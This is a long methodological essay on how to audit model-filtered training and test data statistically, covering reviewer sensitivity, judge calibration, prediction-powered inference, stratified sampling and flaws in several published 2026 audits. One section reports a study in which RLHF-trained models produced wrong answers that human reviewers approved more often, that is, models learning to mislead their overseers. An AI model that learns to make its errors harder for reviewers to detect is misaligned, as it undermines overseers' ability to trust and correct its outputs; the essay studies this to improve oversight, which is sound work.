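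The same problem affected a disputed early study of Covid-19 in Santa Clara County, California. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. A false-positive rate of 1.5% could have produced every positive result. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) compares later analyses of the data. The original researchers' revised interval was 0.7% to 1.8%, and another group's was 0.3% to 2.1%. Both results depend on the true false-positive rate being close to the estimate of about 0.5%.

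When the error rate is low, rechecking the flagged items is therefore usually better than applying a statistical correction. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when errors are common or the auditor has a large set of known-good items. It also applies to models used as judges, which the next section covers.

### How many errors do real reviewers miss?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people approved wrong answers from language models. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The reviewers judged outputs from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people would probably approve.

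Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. The table shows reviewer sensitivity, calculated from these results, and the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding a 1% error rate.

| Task | Wrong outputs caught, before and after RLHF | Reviews needed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings for this task | 59.0% → 34.9% | 507 → 857 |
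| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% → 29.8% | 561 → 1,004 |
| Programs | 70.4% → 52.1% | 425 → 574 |

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort alone does not explain their mistakes. Some incorrect programs passed every test the reviewers wrote.

These figures are now mainly historical, since the models had only about 7 billion parameters. The task was also harder in some ways than reading a short revised answer without a strict time limit. But the experiment suggests a problem for audits of filtered data. A filter trained on human preferences keeps answers that people tend to like, so the bad revisions it accepts may be unusually convincing. If so, reviewers who easily spot bad revisions in the discarded set could still miss many in the accepted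 set.

### When a reviewer and a judge disagree

Comparing a human reviewer's judgments with a model's can reveal disagreements without showing which is right. *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for training chatbots to be less sycophantic and evasive. Each item has a good answer and several flawed ones. A model and four graduate students filtered the items, then a different model and another graduate student audited a random sample of the accepted items.

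| Fault | Model's rate | Human's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic scenario | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Good answer distorts the scenario | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| Flawed answer provides a poor contrast | 8.8% | 4.9% |

The model also reported more faults than the human on all nine detailed criteria. Wang, Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was over-sensitive and that the human's rates were more reliable. They may be right, but the model's higher rates don't show this. For unrealistic scenarios, the same two rates could arise if the human was correct and the model wrongly flagged about 3.3% of good items, or if the model was correct and the human caught only 43% of the faults. A sensitivity of 43% is within the range that Wen and colleagues measured.

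The researchers add up the human's three rates to get an upper bound of 10.8% on the share of items with any fault. The model's rates would give 21.8%. Carefully rereading the items that only the model flagged could have shown whether the human missed faults or the model flagged items that had none. The researchers also don't report the audit's sample size, so readers cannot calculate the sampling error in any of these rates.

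*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's decisions with human ratings. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose which model-written news stories to keep for a study of misinformation, based on whether readers would find them credible and share them. Two people then rated the trustworthiness of 120 accepted stories and 60 rejected ones from 1 to 5, without seeing the judge's decisions.

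The accepted stories averaged 3.24 and the rejected ones 2.95. A randomly picked accepted story would have a higher rating than a randomly picked rejected one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the judge had chosen at random. In a separate test, the raters compared pairs of stories. In 46 pairs, the judge had accepted only one story and both raters preferred the same one. They preferred the accepted story in 29 of these, a result that chance could easily explain.

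The human ratings were unreliable too. The two raters gave the same score only 46% of the time, and one averaged 3.53 while the other averaged 2.75. The judge's credibility score had a correlation of 0.22 with the average human rating. The raters' inconsistency explains only part of this weak correlation, since a judge that scored each story's true trustworthiness perfectly would still have reached about 0.75.

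The judge also applied a slightly different standard, rejecting most stories on the grounds that people wouldn't share them. An audit that compares a filter with reviewers should make sure both apply the same standard.

### Double review and shared mistakes

Two reviewers can read every revision independently, with a third person, the *adjudicator*, settling their disagreements. This helps reviewers apply the standard consistently, but it is an inefficient way to detect rare errors. If each reviewer catches 70% of bad revisions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. They need 328 revisions for a 95% chance of finding a 1% error rate, which takes 656 readings. If only one reviewer reads each revision, 427 readings give the same chance.

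The main benefit of double review is that it helps auditors estimate how many errors the reviewers missed. Suppose a sample contains 100 bad revisions, each reviewer catches 70, and an adjudicator confirms everything that either one flagged. If the reviewers miss errors independently, auditors can estimate the total from the overlap between the two lists, which should be about 49 errors. Each reviewer caught about 70% of the errors the other found, so 70 is probably about 70% of the total. The estimate is therefore 70 × 70 / 49 = 100.

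Shared mistakes make this estimate too low. In the last column below, 30 of the bad revisions look fine to both reviewers.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both reviewers | 49 | 70 |
| Caught by one | 42 | 0 |
| Missed by both | 9 | 30 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 70 |

When the reviewers make the same mistakes, they agree perfectly and seem to catch everything. The adjudicator never sees the 30 revisions that both reviewers passed. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, discusses the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually give a confirmatory test only to people with at least one positive result.

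Reviewers in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues appear to have made some of the same mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with the correct answer. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between reviewers would have been only about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. Reviewers often relied on a few simple tests, so they probably missed many of the same bugs.

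Simple agreement rates are even less informative when most items are good. Two independent reviewers, each with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, agree on about 96% of revisions in a batch where 1% are bad, even though most of each reviewer's flags are wrong. *Cohen's kappa*, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is only 0.22. Kappa cannot detect shared mistakes either, and it would be a perfect 1 in the last column of the table.

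### Hiding the filter's verdict

Reviewers may trust a machine's verdict too much, which is known as *automation bias*. If they know that a filter scored a revision 9 out of 10, they may read it less carefully and miss the same errors the filter missed. Kanaan and colleagues avoided this by giving their raters only an identifier, the topic and the text.

Reviewers who read only accepted revisions know the filter approved them all, so hiding the score is not enough. The auditor can mix in some discarded revisions, which a full audit needs to sample anyway. To find out whether the filter's verdict influences reviewers, the auditor can show it for a random half of the items and compare how many known errors reviewers catch in each half.

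Kanaan and colleagues checked an automatic scorer that decided whether a model had carried out a harmful request. Two people labelled 60 cases without seeing the scorer's decisions. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the scorer's on 29 of the 30 cases it had marked harmful and 27 of the 30 it had marked harmless. Sampling both groups revealed mistakes in each direction, but 30 cases per group are too few to measure either error rate precisely.

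### Planted errors and specialist reviewers

An auditor can measure reviewers' sensitivity directly by planting known-bad revisions in their queue, which also accounts for errors that every reviewer misses. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. A cautious auditor who plans for 66% would need 453 reviews to detect a 1% error rate, instead of the 373 needed at 80%. Planted items do not count towards the batch's error rate, and the developer must keep them out of the training data.

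The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Crude examples from the discard pile would make reviewers look better than they are, so the planted set should also include subtle errors from earlier audits and plausible answers that specialists have deliberately made wrong. Reviewers may read more carefully if they notice that bad items are common, so planted items should make up a small part of the queue.

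Specialists can catch errors that ordinary reviewers lack the knowledge to see, such as a wrong drug dose in a fluent answer. If a pharmacist catches 90% of dosing errors and an ordinary reviewer catches 50%, the pharmacist needs 332 reviews to detect a 1% error rate and the ordinary reviewer needs 598. The pharmacist is therefore cheaper overall if each of their reviews costs less than 1.8 times as much as an ordinary reviewer's.

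A developer could instead have a specialist reread some of the revisions that ordinary reviewers passed, but this is a weak check when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers pass 972 of 1,000 revisions, including two bad ones. A specialist who rereads 200 of the 972 has only a 37% chance of finding either. Even if the specialist found none, reviewers could still have missed about a dozen errors, more than the ten bad revisions in the original sample. Specialists are therefore more useful for reviewing risky categories from the start and for writing the errors to plant in other reviewers' queues.

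## Can a second model reduce the number of human reviews?

A language model can judge every revision in the accepted set, usually for far less than people would cost. It can replace human reviewers once they have measured its error rates, make an estimate based on human labels more precise, or help the team choose which revisions to read. In the example below, the best of these uses lets the team estimate the overall error rate as precisely with 600 human reviews as it could with 1,850 reviews of randomly chosen revisions. But the model saves almost no human reviews when the team needs to show that few errors remain among the revisions the model approves.

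In the example, the filter accepts 100,000 revisions, of which 1.8% are bad. The judge flags 80% of the bad revisions and 2% of the good ones. It therefore flags 3,404 revisions, of which 1,440 are bad and 1,964 are good, and it misses 360 bad ones.

### Using a calibrated judge instead of people

The judge flags 3.4% of the set, nearly twice the true error rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate, as it does for human reviewers, once the team has measured how often the judge flags bad revisions and how often it flags good ones. The same variance formula applies, so more judge verdicts cannot remove the uncertainty about those two rates.

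Choi and colleagues compare the human labels needed for direct reading with those needed to calibrate the judge, at the same precision. Let *Se* be the share of bad revisions the judge flags and *F* the share of good ones. If the judge reads so much that its verdicts add almost no sampling error, the ratio is

p(1 − p)(Se − F)² / [p√(Se(1 − Se)) + (1 − p)√(F(1 − F))]².

A ratio above 1 means the judge reduces the number of human labels needed. In the example the ratio is 0.51, so the team would need about 1,170 calibration labels to match 600 ordinary reviews. The judge is right on 97.7% of revisions, but most of that accuracy comes from approving good ones. Because 98.2% of the revisions are good, a judge that approved everything would be right 98.2% of the time without distinguishing good revisions from bad. If 30% of the revisions were bad, the team's judge would have a ratio of 2.7, and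 about 220 labels would replace 600 reviews.

The ratio also overstates how much the judge helps because it leaves out the reviews needed to find bad revisions for calibration. The ideal 1,170 labels would include about 58 bad revisions, and finding that many by reviewing revisions at random would take about 3,200 reviews.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions, the text-only MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, which includes images. This gave 56 judge-target pairs on each set and about 470,000 verdicts in total. Only 6 pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro.

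The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% accuracy and a ratio of 1.45, which would reduce the number of labels needed by 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5 with 84% accuracy, but its ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of correct answers but also 40% of wrong ones.

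The judge also has fees, so in the six successful pairs it saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $5 per label, the judge would save money in five of the six. These are best cases, because the ratio assumes an ideal mix of calibration items and compares the judge with a simple random sample, not a stratified one.

### Correcting the judge's average

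Human labels go further if the team uses them to correct the judge's average directly. Let *y* be 1 for a bad revision and 0 for a good one, and let *f* be 1 if the judge flags it and 0 otherwise. For every revision,

y = f + (y − f).

Averaging both sides over the accepted set gives the bad-acceptance rate as the judge's flagged rate plus the average correction. The team knows the flagged rate exactly, because the judge has read everything, and can estimate the average correction from a random sample that people read:

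p̂ = (average of f over all revisions) + (average of y − f over the human sample).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this idea into a general method and named it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They point out that survey statisticians already knew this version as the difference estimator. This estimator is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the random sample measures the judge's average error.

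Suppose people read 600 revisions and find 11 bad ones, of which the judge flagged 9. The judge also flagged 12 good revisions in the sample. Each miss adds 1 to the correction and each false alarm subtracts 1, so the estimate is

3.40% + (2 − 12)/600 = 1.74%.

This estimate is close to the truth, but the judge has made it less precise. The variance depends on how much y − f varies, and the expected standard error is 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for human review alone. The judge wrongly flags 1.96% of all revisions and correctly flags only 1.44%, so it adds more noise than it removes. When errors are rare, the correction is more precise than human review alone only if more than about half of the judge's flags are right. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 2%, three-quarters of the flags would be right and the standard error would fall to 0.38 points.

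Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve part of this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

p̂ = λ × (average of f over all revisions) + (average of y − λf over the human sample).

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is the covariance of *y* and *f* divided by the variance of *f*, or 0.42 in the example. With that weight, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from human review alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers'. Here ρ is 0.57, so the variance falls by 33%.

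### Small samples and rare errors

In practice the team has to estimate the best weight, often from the same labels, and the error in that estimate can cancel the benefit of using the judge. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version that splits the human sample in half and uses each half to set the weight for the other. With n human reviews of normally distributed data, this version beats human review alone only if the judge's correlation with the human labels exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2). A judge with a correlation of 0.57 would pass that threshold after about a dozen reviews.

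When errors are rare, people must review many more items before the judge helps. By the paper's exact formula for other kinds of data, the judge in the example makes the estimate worse until people have read about 190 revisions. A sample of that size contains only three or four bad ones, too few to show how well the judge's flags match them. With 600 reviews, the variance falls by about 22% instead of 33%.

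Using the full sample both to set the weight and to measure the error also makes the interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that 95% intervals built this way contained the true value only 87% of the time.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found the same weakness when estimating how often chatbots refuse requests. With few labels, PPI++ had up to 20% more error than using human labels alone for some chatbots. It did worst where the automatic verdicts hardly varied, which is also the case when a judge flags only 3% of revisions. Adding a penalty that pulls the weight towards zero turned that loss into a gain of about 10%.

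A developer who has audited similar batches can avoid the problem by fixing the weight in advance, because any weight chosen without looking at the new labels leaves the estimate unbiased. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the guarantee also requires the judge's predictions to be made independently of the audit data. Minder and colleagues, for example, rewrote their judge's prompt about 50 times to match human reviews, so a team could not reuse those reviews to correct the judge.

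### Choosing what people read

The judge's verdict can also define two strata, flagged and approved. If the team divides 600 reviews between them in proportion to size, it reads about 20 flagged revisions and 580 approved ones. This cuts the variance by 33%, as the best weight does, but the team doesn't have to estimate a weight.

Neyman allocation does much better, cutting the variance by 68%. It assigns 133 reviews to the flagged revisions, where the outcome is uncertain, and 467 to the approved ones. For each way of using 600 human labels, the table shows how many reviews of randomly chosen revisions would give an equally precise estimate of the overall rate.

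| Share of bad / good revisions the judge flags | Accuracy | Calibrated judge | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best weight, or proportional strata | Neyman strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 0.5% | 99.1% | 1,150 | 1,250 | 1,460 | 2,310 |
| 80% / 2% | 97.7% | 310 | 460 | 890 | 1,850 |
| 30% / 2% | 96.8% | 40 | 330 | 640 | 730 |
| 0% / 0% | 98.2% | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The last two columns assume that the team already knows the best weight or roughly the right allocation. It is also hard to get a reliable interval from the Neyman figures. With the judge in the second row, there is a 17% chance that the 467 approved revisions include no bad ones. The usual formula would then treat the judge's misses as zero, so the team should use an exact upper bound for the approved revisions.

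*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines strata with the correction. The method groups items by the judge's score, gives each group its own weight, and adds up the corrected rates in proportion to group size. This helps when a judge is lenient on some items and harsh on others. More human labels go to groups where the judge's errors are expected to vary most, based on its stated confidence. On a dataset of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave an interval about as narrow as 600 human ratings alone would have given. The guarantee behind these intervals holds only for large samples, which is a serious limitation when a group might contain one bad revision or none.

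Most of the gain seems to come from the grouping. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the effects of grouping and correction separately, using three sets of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems. On the preference data, sampling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling from ten groups. With the groups in place, the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 5% of the error across all the datasets. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a plain weighted average of the human labels.

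*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives each item its own chance of human review, π, which is higher where the model is less certain. To keep the estimate unbiased, an item contributes the model's prediction, *f*, if nobody reviews it, and *f* + (*y* − *f*)/π if someone does, where *y* is the human label. Shekhar and colleagues use AI predictions similarly in their financial audits.

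This approach relies on the judge being uncertain about the revisions it is likely to misjudge. A bad revision that the judge approves with high confidence is unlikely to be reviewed, and if it is reviewed, its heavy weight can make the estimate unstable, as with Pinterest's risk scores. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) warn in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimate worse than one from random sampling. Their method combines uncertainty-based and random sampling and is designed never to do worse than random sampling alone.

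Liu and colleagues show how overconfidence causes this. When they used the judge's confidence to divide reviews among the score groups, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 50%, but rose by 72% for one. For that system, the judge rated the answers in its top group as almost certain to be supported by evidence, so the rule cut that group's reviews from 25 to 5. People found only 77% of those answers supported. Liu and colleagues also adapted the robust method to these data. It beat its random-sampling version for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple proportional sampling from score groups for only 4.

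### Adaptive audits that can stop at any time

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine a correction and adaptive sampling with a confidence sequence, so the team can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. Their system handles items one at a time:

1. One or more judge models score the item.
2. A statistical model trained on the earlier human labels predicts what a person would say, and how uncertain that prediction is.
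3. The system sends the item to a person with a probability proportional to the uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. It uses the scores and any new label to update the interval, giving more weight to labels that had a low chance of collection.

The budget was 20% of the items, or about 2,000 human labels in a stream of 10,000. In simulations and on three real datasets, the 95% intervals contained the true value throughout the stream in more than 95% of runs.

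One test measured how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. The system needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best rival method. For the same width, it needed 483 labels instead of 566 to estimate the political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 to estimate the share of headlines that were misinformation.

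Those savings are relative to other methods that use judges. The simulation allows a rough comparison with human review alone, because the researchers also calculated ordinary intervals at the end of the stream. With about 2,000 labels, the system's interval was 3.4 points wide. A simple random sample would need about 3,300 labels to produce an interval of the same width.

The system uses human labels to learn where people's verdicts are hard to predict, and Gao and colleagues found that this mattered. Sending people the items on which the judges were undecided gave about the same results as random sampling, and sending the items on which the judges disagreed gave markedly worse results.

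None of the experiments involved rare errors. The true values were all between 50% and 62%, where an interval 10 points wide is informative. An interval that wide would be useless at a bad-acceptance rate of 1.8%, and no one has shown that the savings would be similar at such a low rate. The method also assumes that human labels are correct and that the mix of items stays the same.

### When the judge resembles the filter

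A judge has to find bad revisions that the filter missed, so its record on unfiltered data can be very misleading. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 bad revisions, the filter stops 900 of them, and the judge would flag 800 of the original 1,000. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, the judge flags 80 of the 100 that got through. But if it recognises mostly the same faults as the filter, 770 of the 800 might be among those the filter stopped. The judge would then flag only 30 of the remaining 100, so its sensitivity on the accepted set would be 30% instead of 80%.

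The third row of the table shows the effect. The judge is still 96.8% accurate, but even with the best weight, 600 labels are worth only 640 random reviews. If the team has to estimate the weight by splitting the sample, the gain shrinks to about 1%. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, a judge identical to the filter would approve the entire accepted set.

Using a different model may not avoid this, because different language models often make highly correlated errors, according to earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite. They tested their method with judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and with judges that all failed on the same 8% of items. The intervals remained reliable in both tests because people still read a random selection of every kind of item. Shared errors therefore make the judges less useful, but they do not bias the estimate as long as every item has a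 chance of review.

That protection disappears if people read only the revisions the judge flags. With the 30% judge, a team could read all 2,504 flagged revisions and find 540 bad ones. Another 1,260 would remain among the 97,496 that both models approved, and reading the flagged revisions would not reveal them.

A better judge approves fewer bad revisions, but it does not reduce the number of reviews needed to prove that few remain. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the approved revisions are bad, people must read 598 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. They would need to read the same number if no judge had screened the set.

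Using the judge's sensitivity to estimate how many bad revisions it missed would still require some of this reading. If the judge catches 80% of bad revisions and people confirm 1,440 among its flags, about 360 should remain. But the 80% has to hold for the accepted set, and checking that means finding bad revisions that the judge approved. In the sample of 600, the judge flagged 9 of the 11 bad revisions, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 48% to 98%. Calibrating on the discard pile would overstate the judge's sensitivity, as it would that of human reviewers, especially if the judge resembles the filter.

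## What could published audits of filtered data have shown?

Six audits published in 2026 give an idea of how much people learn from the number of reviews they do. Four of them could not have shown that fewer than 2% of the accepted items were bad, even if reviewers had found no faults. Several also report their results in a way that is easy to misread.

Four of the six concern data for testing models, but the statistics are the same as for training data. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) built a test of document search from company reports, patents and laws. One model extracted short facts, another wrote questions about them, and GPT-5 Nano filtered both. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) generated statements to test whether models are logically consistent, and filtered them with a small model. *IncompeBench* (Clavié, Turner and colleagues,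 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to label how well songs match search queries. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked a model that judges whether audio chatbots give harmful answers.

The other two concern training data. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built a set of about 534,000 medical questions and answers. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) introduces a set of transcripts in which an AI agent delegates work to other agents and decides which files and tools those agents may use.

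The table gives exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, recalculated from the published figures.

| Audit | Who read how many items | How the items were drawn | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Lee, facts | 8 researchers, 240 items, one reader each | Half accepted, half rejected | 8 of 120 accepted facts bad (6.7%) | 2.9% to 12.7% |
| Cho and Lee, questions | The same 8, another 240 items | Half accepted, half rejected | 12 of 120 accepted questions bad (10.0%) | 5.3% to 16.8% |
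| Richardson and colleagues | 2 authors, 250 items, of which the filter accepted 136 | 50 at random from each of five sets, before filtering | 8 of 136 bad (5.9%) according to the stricter reader | 2.6% to 11.3% |
| Clavié and colleagues | 3 annotators, 385 items, all read by all three | Stratified by label and type of query | 1% to 17% of labels wrong, depending on the label | Needs weights |
| Lin and colleagues | People, 500 items | Stratified across five models | Kappa of 0.811 | Does not follow from kappa |
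| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | 1 clinician, 60 items | Not stated | 10 rejected (16.7%), 6 with factual errors (10.0%) | 8.3% to 28.5%, and 3.8% to 20.5% |
| *From Procedures to Permissions* | No people; a second model, 100 items | At random, before filtering | The two models disagreed on 9 | 4.2% to 16.4% (disagreement, not error) |

### Dividing by the wrong total

Cho and Lee's main finding was that only 4.2% of the items they audited were faults that the filter had missed. Their full counts follow.

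| | Accepted, good | Accepted, bad | Rejected, good | Rejected, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 112 | 8 | 51 | 69 |
| Questions | 108 | 12 | 59 | 61 |

The published figure of 4.2% is the 20 bad items the filter accepted divided by all 480 audited items. But the filter had rejected 240 of those items, so they could not have been bad acceptances. Among the 240 items it accepted, the rate is 8.3%, twice the published figure.

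The published figure also depends on how many rejected items the researchers chose to read. If they had read 1,000 more, the same 20 missed faults would have made up only 1.4% of the audit, even though the accepted data would have been no better.

The separate error rates of 6.7% for facts and 10.0% for questions are more useful than the combined 8.3%, which averages two filters that work on different things and so doesn't describe any real dataset. With 120 accepted items per filter, the intervals are wide. Even if the audit had found no errors, the upper bound on each filter's error rate would have been 2.5%.

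The rate for questions may not apply to the finished test either. After filtering, the pipeline ranks the surviving versions of each question and keeps only the best, which may remove some of the remaining faults. If this step removed none, about 173 of the 1,730 questions from the three audited subjects would be bad. The test has another 688 questions based on Wikipedia, which the reviewers did not sample.

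### Why an evenly split sample needs weights

Cho and Lee also report that the filter caught 69 of the 77 bad facts in the sample, or 89.6%. They calculated this figure as if accepted and rejected facts were equally common, but the filter accepted about 57% of the facts from the three subjects, so each accepted fact in the sample represents more facts than each rejected one.

With each group weighted by its size, bad accepted facts make up 0.569 × 6.7% = 3.8% of all facts, and bad rejected facts make up 0.431 × 57.5% = 24.8%. The filter therefore rejected 24.8 / (24.8 + 3.8) = 87% of the bad facts. It also rejected 26% of the good facts, compared with 31% when the groups are not weighted by size.

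The correction is small because the filter accepted about half of the facts. Many filters accept far more. If this one had accepted 95% of the facts and the reviewers had found the same faults, it would have caught only 31% of the bad facts, not the 89.6% calculated from the raw counts.

The 6.7% error rate among accepted facts needs a different correction. The sample has equal numbers of facts from each subject, but about 39% of the accepted facts come from company reports, 37% from patents and 24% from laws. Readers cannot apply these weights without error counts for each subject. If all eight bad facts came from laws, the weighted rate would be 4.7%, and if they all came from company reports, it would be 7.8%.

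Clavié and colleagues have a more serious version of this problem. They set their sample size at 385 using the standard formula for a margin of error of five points, which assumes a simple random sample, but then drew a stratified sample to cover all four labels, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The model's labels matched the human ones 99%, 83%, 93% and 94% of the time across the four labels, and the researchers report the unweighted average of 92%.

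That average would describe the full set of about 128,000 labels only if all four were equally common. If 60% of the labels were 1s and the other three were equally common, about 12% of all labels would be wrong, instead of 8%. The five-point margin also does not apply to individual labels. If the sample had about 96 items per label, the error rate for label 1 could be from 10% to 26%.

The list of corrections also cannot come from these 385 items alone. Clavié and colleagues report that about 0.5% of the wrong 1s should have been 3s, but one item is 0.5% of a group only if the group has about 200 items. Even if all 385 items had been labelled 1, an error rate of 17% would give only about 65 wrong labels. The percentages may come from a larger set of reviews or contain a mistake, and publishing the counts would have shown which.

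In other ways, this was the most careful review of the six. All three annotators, one of them a professional musician, judged every item independently without seeing the model's label, and then discussed their disagreements. Cho and Lee do not say in their account of the review whether their reviewers could see how the filter had classified each item.

### How a large audit becomes a small one

Richardson and colleagues sampled items before the filter ran, so they did not need weights within each set. A random sample of unfiltered items contains accepted and rejected ones in roughly their natural proportions. The disadvantage is that the filter then rejects many of the items people have read. It accepted between 22 and 38 of the 50 items in each set.

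The paper concludes that the items the filter keeps are "reliably correct". In one set, both readers approved all 28 accepted items, but a sample of that size would contain no bad items 24% of the time even if 5% of the set were bad. The upper bound on that set's error rate is 10%. In the worst set, the stricter reader rejected 3 of 25 items, which gives an interval of 2.5% to 31% for the error rate.

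Combining the five sets is more informative. The published percentages imply that one reader rejected 8 of the 136 accepted items (5.9%) and the other rejected 5 (3.7%). Weighting the sets by their final sizes leaves both rates the same to one decimal place.

The rejected items show that the filter was very strict. In one set, both readers approved 39 of the 50 items but the filter accepted only 22, so at least 17 of the 28 items it rejected were good. A developer with plenty of data may find this acceptable, but a sample of only accepted items would not have revealed it.

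The loss is greater when a pipeline has several filters in a row. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, used models to find research papers that build decision trees from legally protected data, such as health records. They planned a human audit for every filter and used the results to correct their counts, a practice developers could usefully copy. For the first filter, a reviewer checked 1,000 records.

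A sample of 1,000 records is large for auditing the first filter, but few of those records pass the last one. The pipeline started with 19,405 records and kept 8,386 after the first filter, 4,686 after the second and 596 after the third. A proportional sample of 1,000 would contain about 432 records that passed the first filter, 241 that passed the second and only 31 that passed the third. Even if all 31 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 9%. An auditor who wants to know the quality of the final data should draw a new sample from it.

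### Reporting agreement instead of errors

Lin and colleagues had people review 500 items, the largest human review of the six. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.811 between the people and the model judge, and that the judge was systematically too conservative. But different numbers of errors can produce the same kappa.

If the people and the judge each marked half of the answers as harmful, a kappa of 0.811 would mean that they disagreed on about 47 of the 500. If they each marked only 10%, the same kappa would mean about 17 disagreements. A table of counts for the four combinations of verdicts would let readers calculate kappa, the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful answers missed.

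The check in *From Procedures to Permissions* compared two models' verdicts and included no human ones. GLM-5.2 produced the agent transcripts and also judged them, keeping 2,871 of 4,413 for training. The researchers then had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 random transcripts from the unfiltered set, and the two models agreed on 91.

The researchers accurately describe this as a test of how much the result depends on the choice of judge. It does not measure how many bad transcripts entered the training data. The filter should have accepted about 65 of the 100 transcripts. If all nine disagreements were about accepted transcripts, GPT-6 Sol would have rejected about 14% of the accepted data, or roughly 400 transcripts. If all nine were about rejected transcripts, GPT-6 Sol would have kept everything in the sample that the filter kept. In either case, the test could not detect faults that both models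 missed.

Having a person read the nine disputed transcripts would have been an easy improvement. But to estimate the error rate, people would also have had to read a random sample of the accepted transcripts on which the models agreed.

### Auditing a version that no longer exists

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues are unusual in publishing confidence intervals for their human audit. Their clinician rejected 10 of 60 items, and they report an interval of 9% to 28%, which matches Wilson's method. They then used the faults to improve the pipeline, for example by regenerating answers that were cut off and dropping questions where the model never reached the expected answer.

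This is a sensible use of a small audit, but it means the 16.7% rejection rate describes data that nobody will train on. No clinician audited the final set. Two model judges each screened about 800 items, and their weighted flag rates for the set were an estimated 12.2% and 9.7%.

Comparing the judges with the clinician on the original 60 items tests whether these flags can stand in for human verdicts. Under the same flagging rule, the first judge flagged 9 of the 10 items the clinician had rejected and 17 of the 50 the clinician had accepted. The second flagged 8 and 11, respectively. With these error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives impossible estimates of −39% and −21% for the final set.

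The judges' false-alarm rates must therefore have been much lower on the final data, possibly because the clinician read only synthetic items, while 37% of the final set comes from existing public question collections. The improvements to the pipeline may also have removed whatever triggered the false alarms. Either way, the flags do not measure how many items a clinician would reject. The judges are also a weak check for specific faults. Each caught 3 of the 6 factual errors the clinician found, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 12% to 88%.

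A new random sample of 60 items would have been enough to confirm a large improvement. If none had been rejected, the upper bound would have been 4.9%, well below the lower end of the original interval.

### The gap for data written to a constitution

None of these audits covers answers that a model has revised to fit a constitution. There is less published human evidence for the pipelines described earlier that produce such answers. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Lowet and Kurzeja published a human estimate of how many bad items remained.

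Minder and colleagues used their 83 human-reviewed reflections to tune the judge. Even a fresh sample of that size would have been far too small to check the finished data. If people had read 83 accepted reflections and found no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate would have been 3.5%, or about 1.8 million of the 51.4 million annotated documents.

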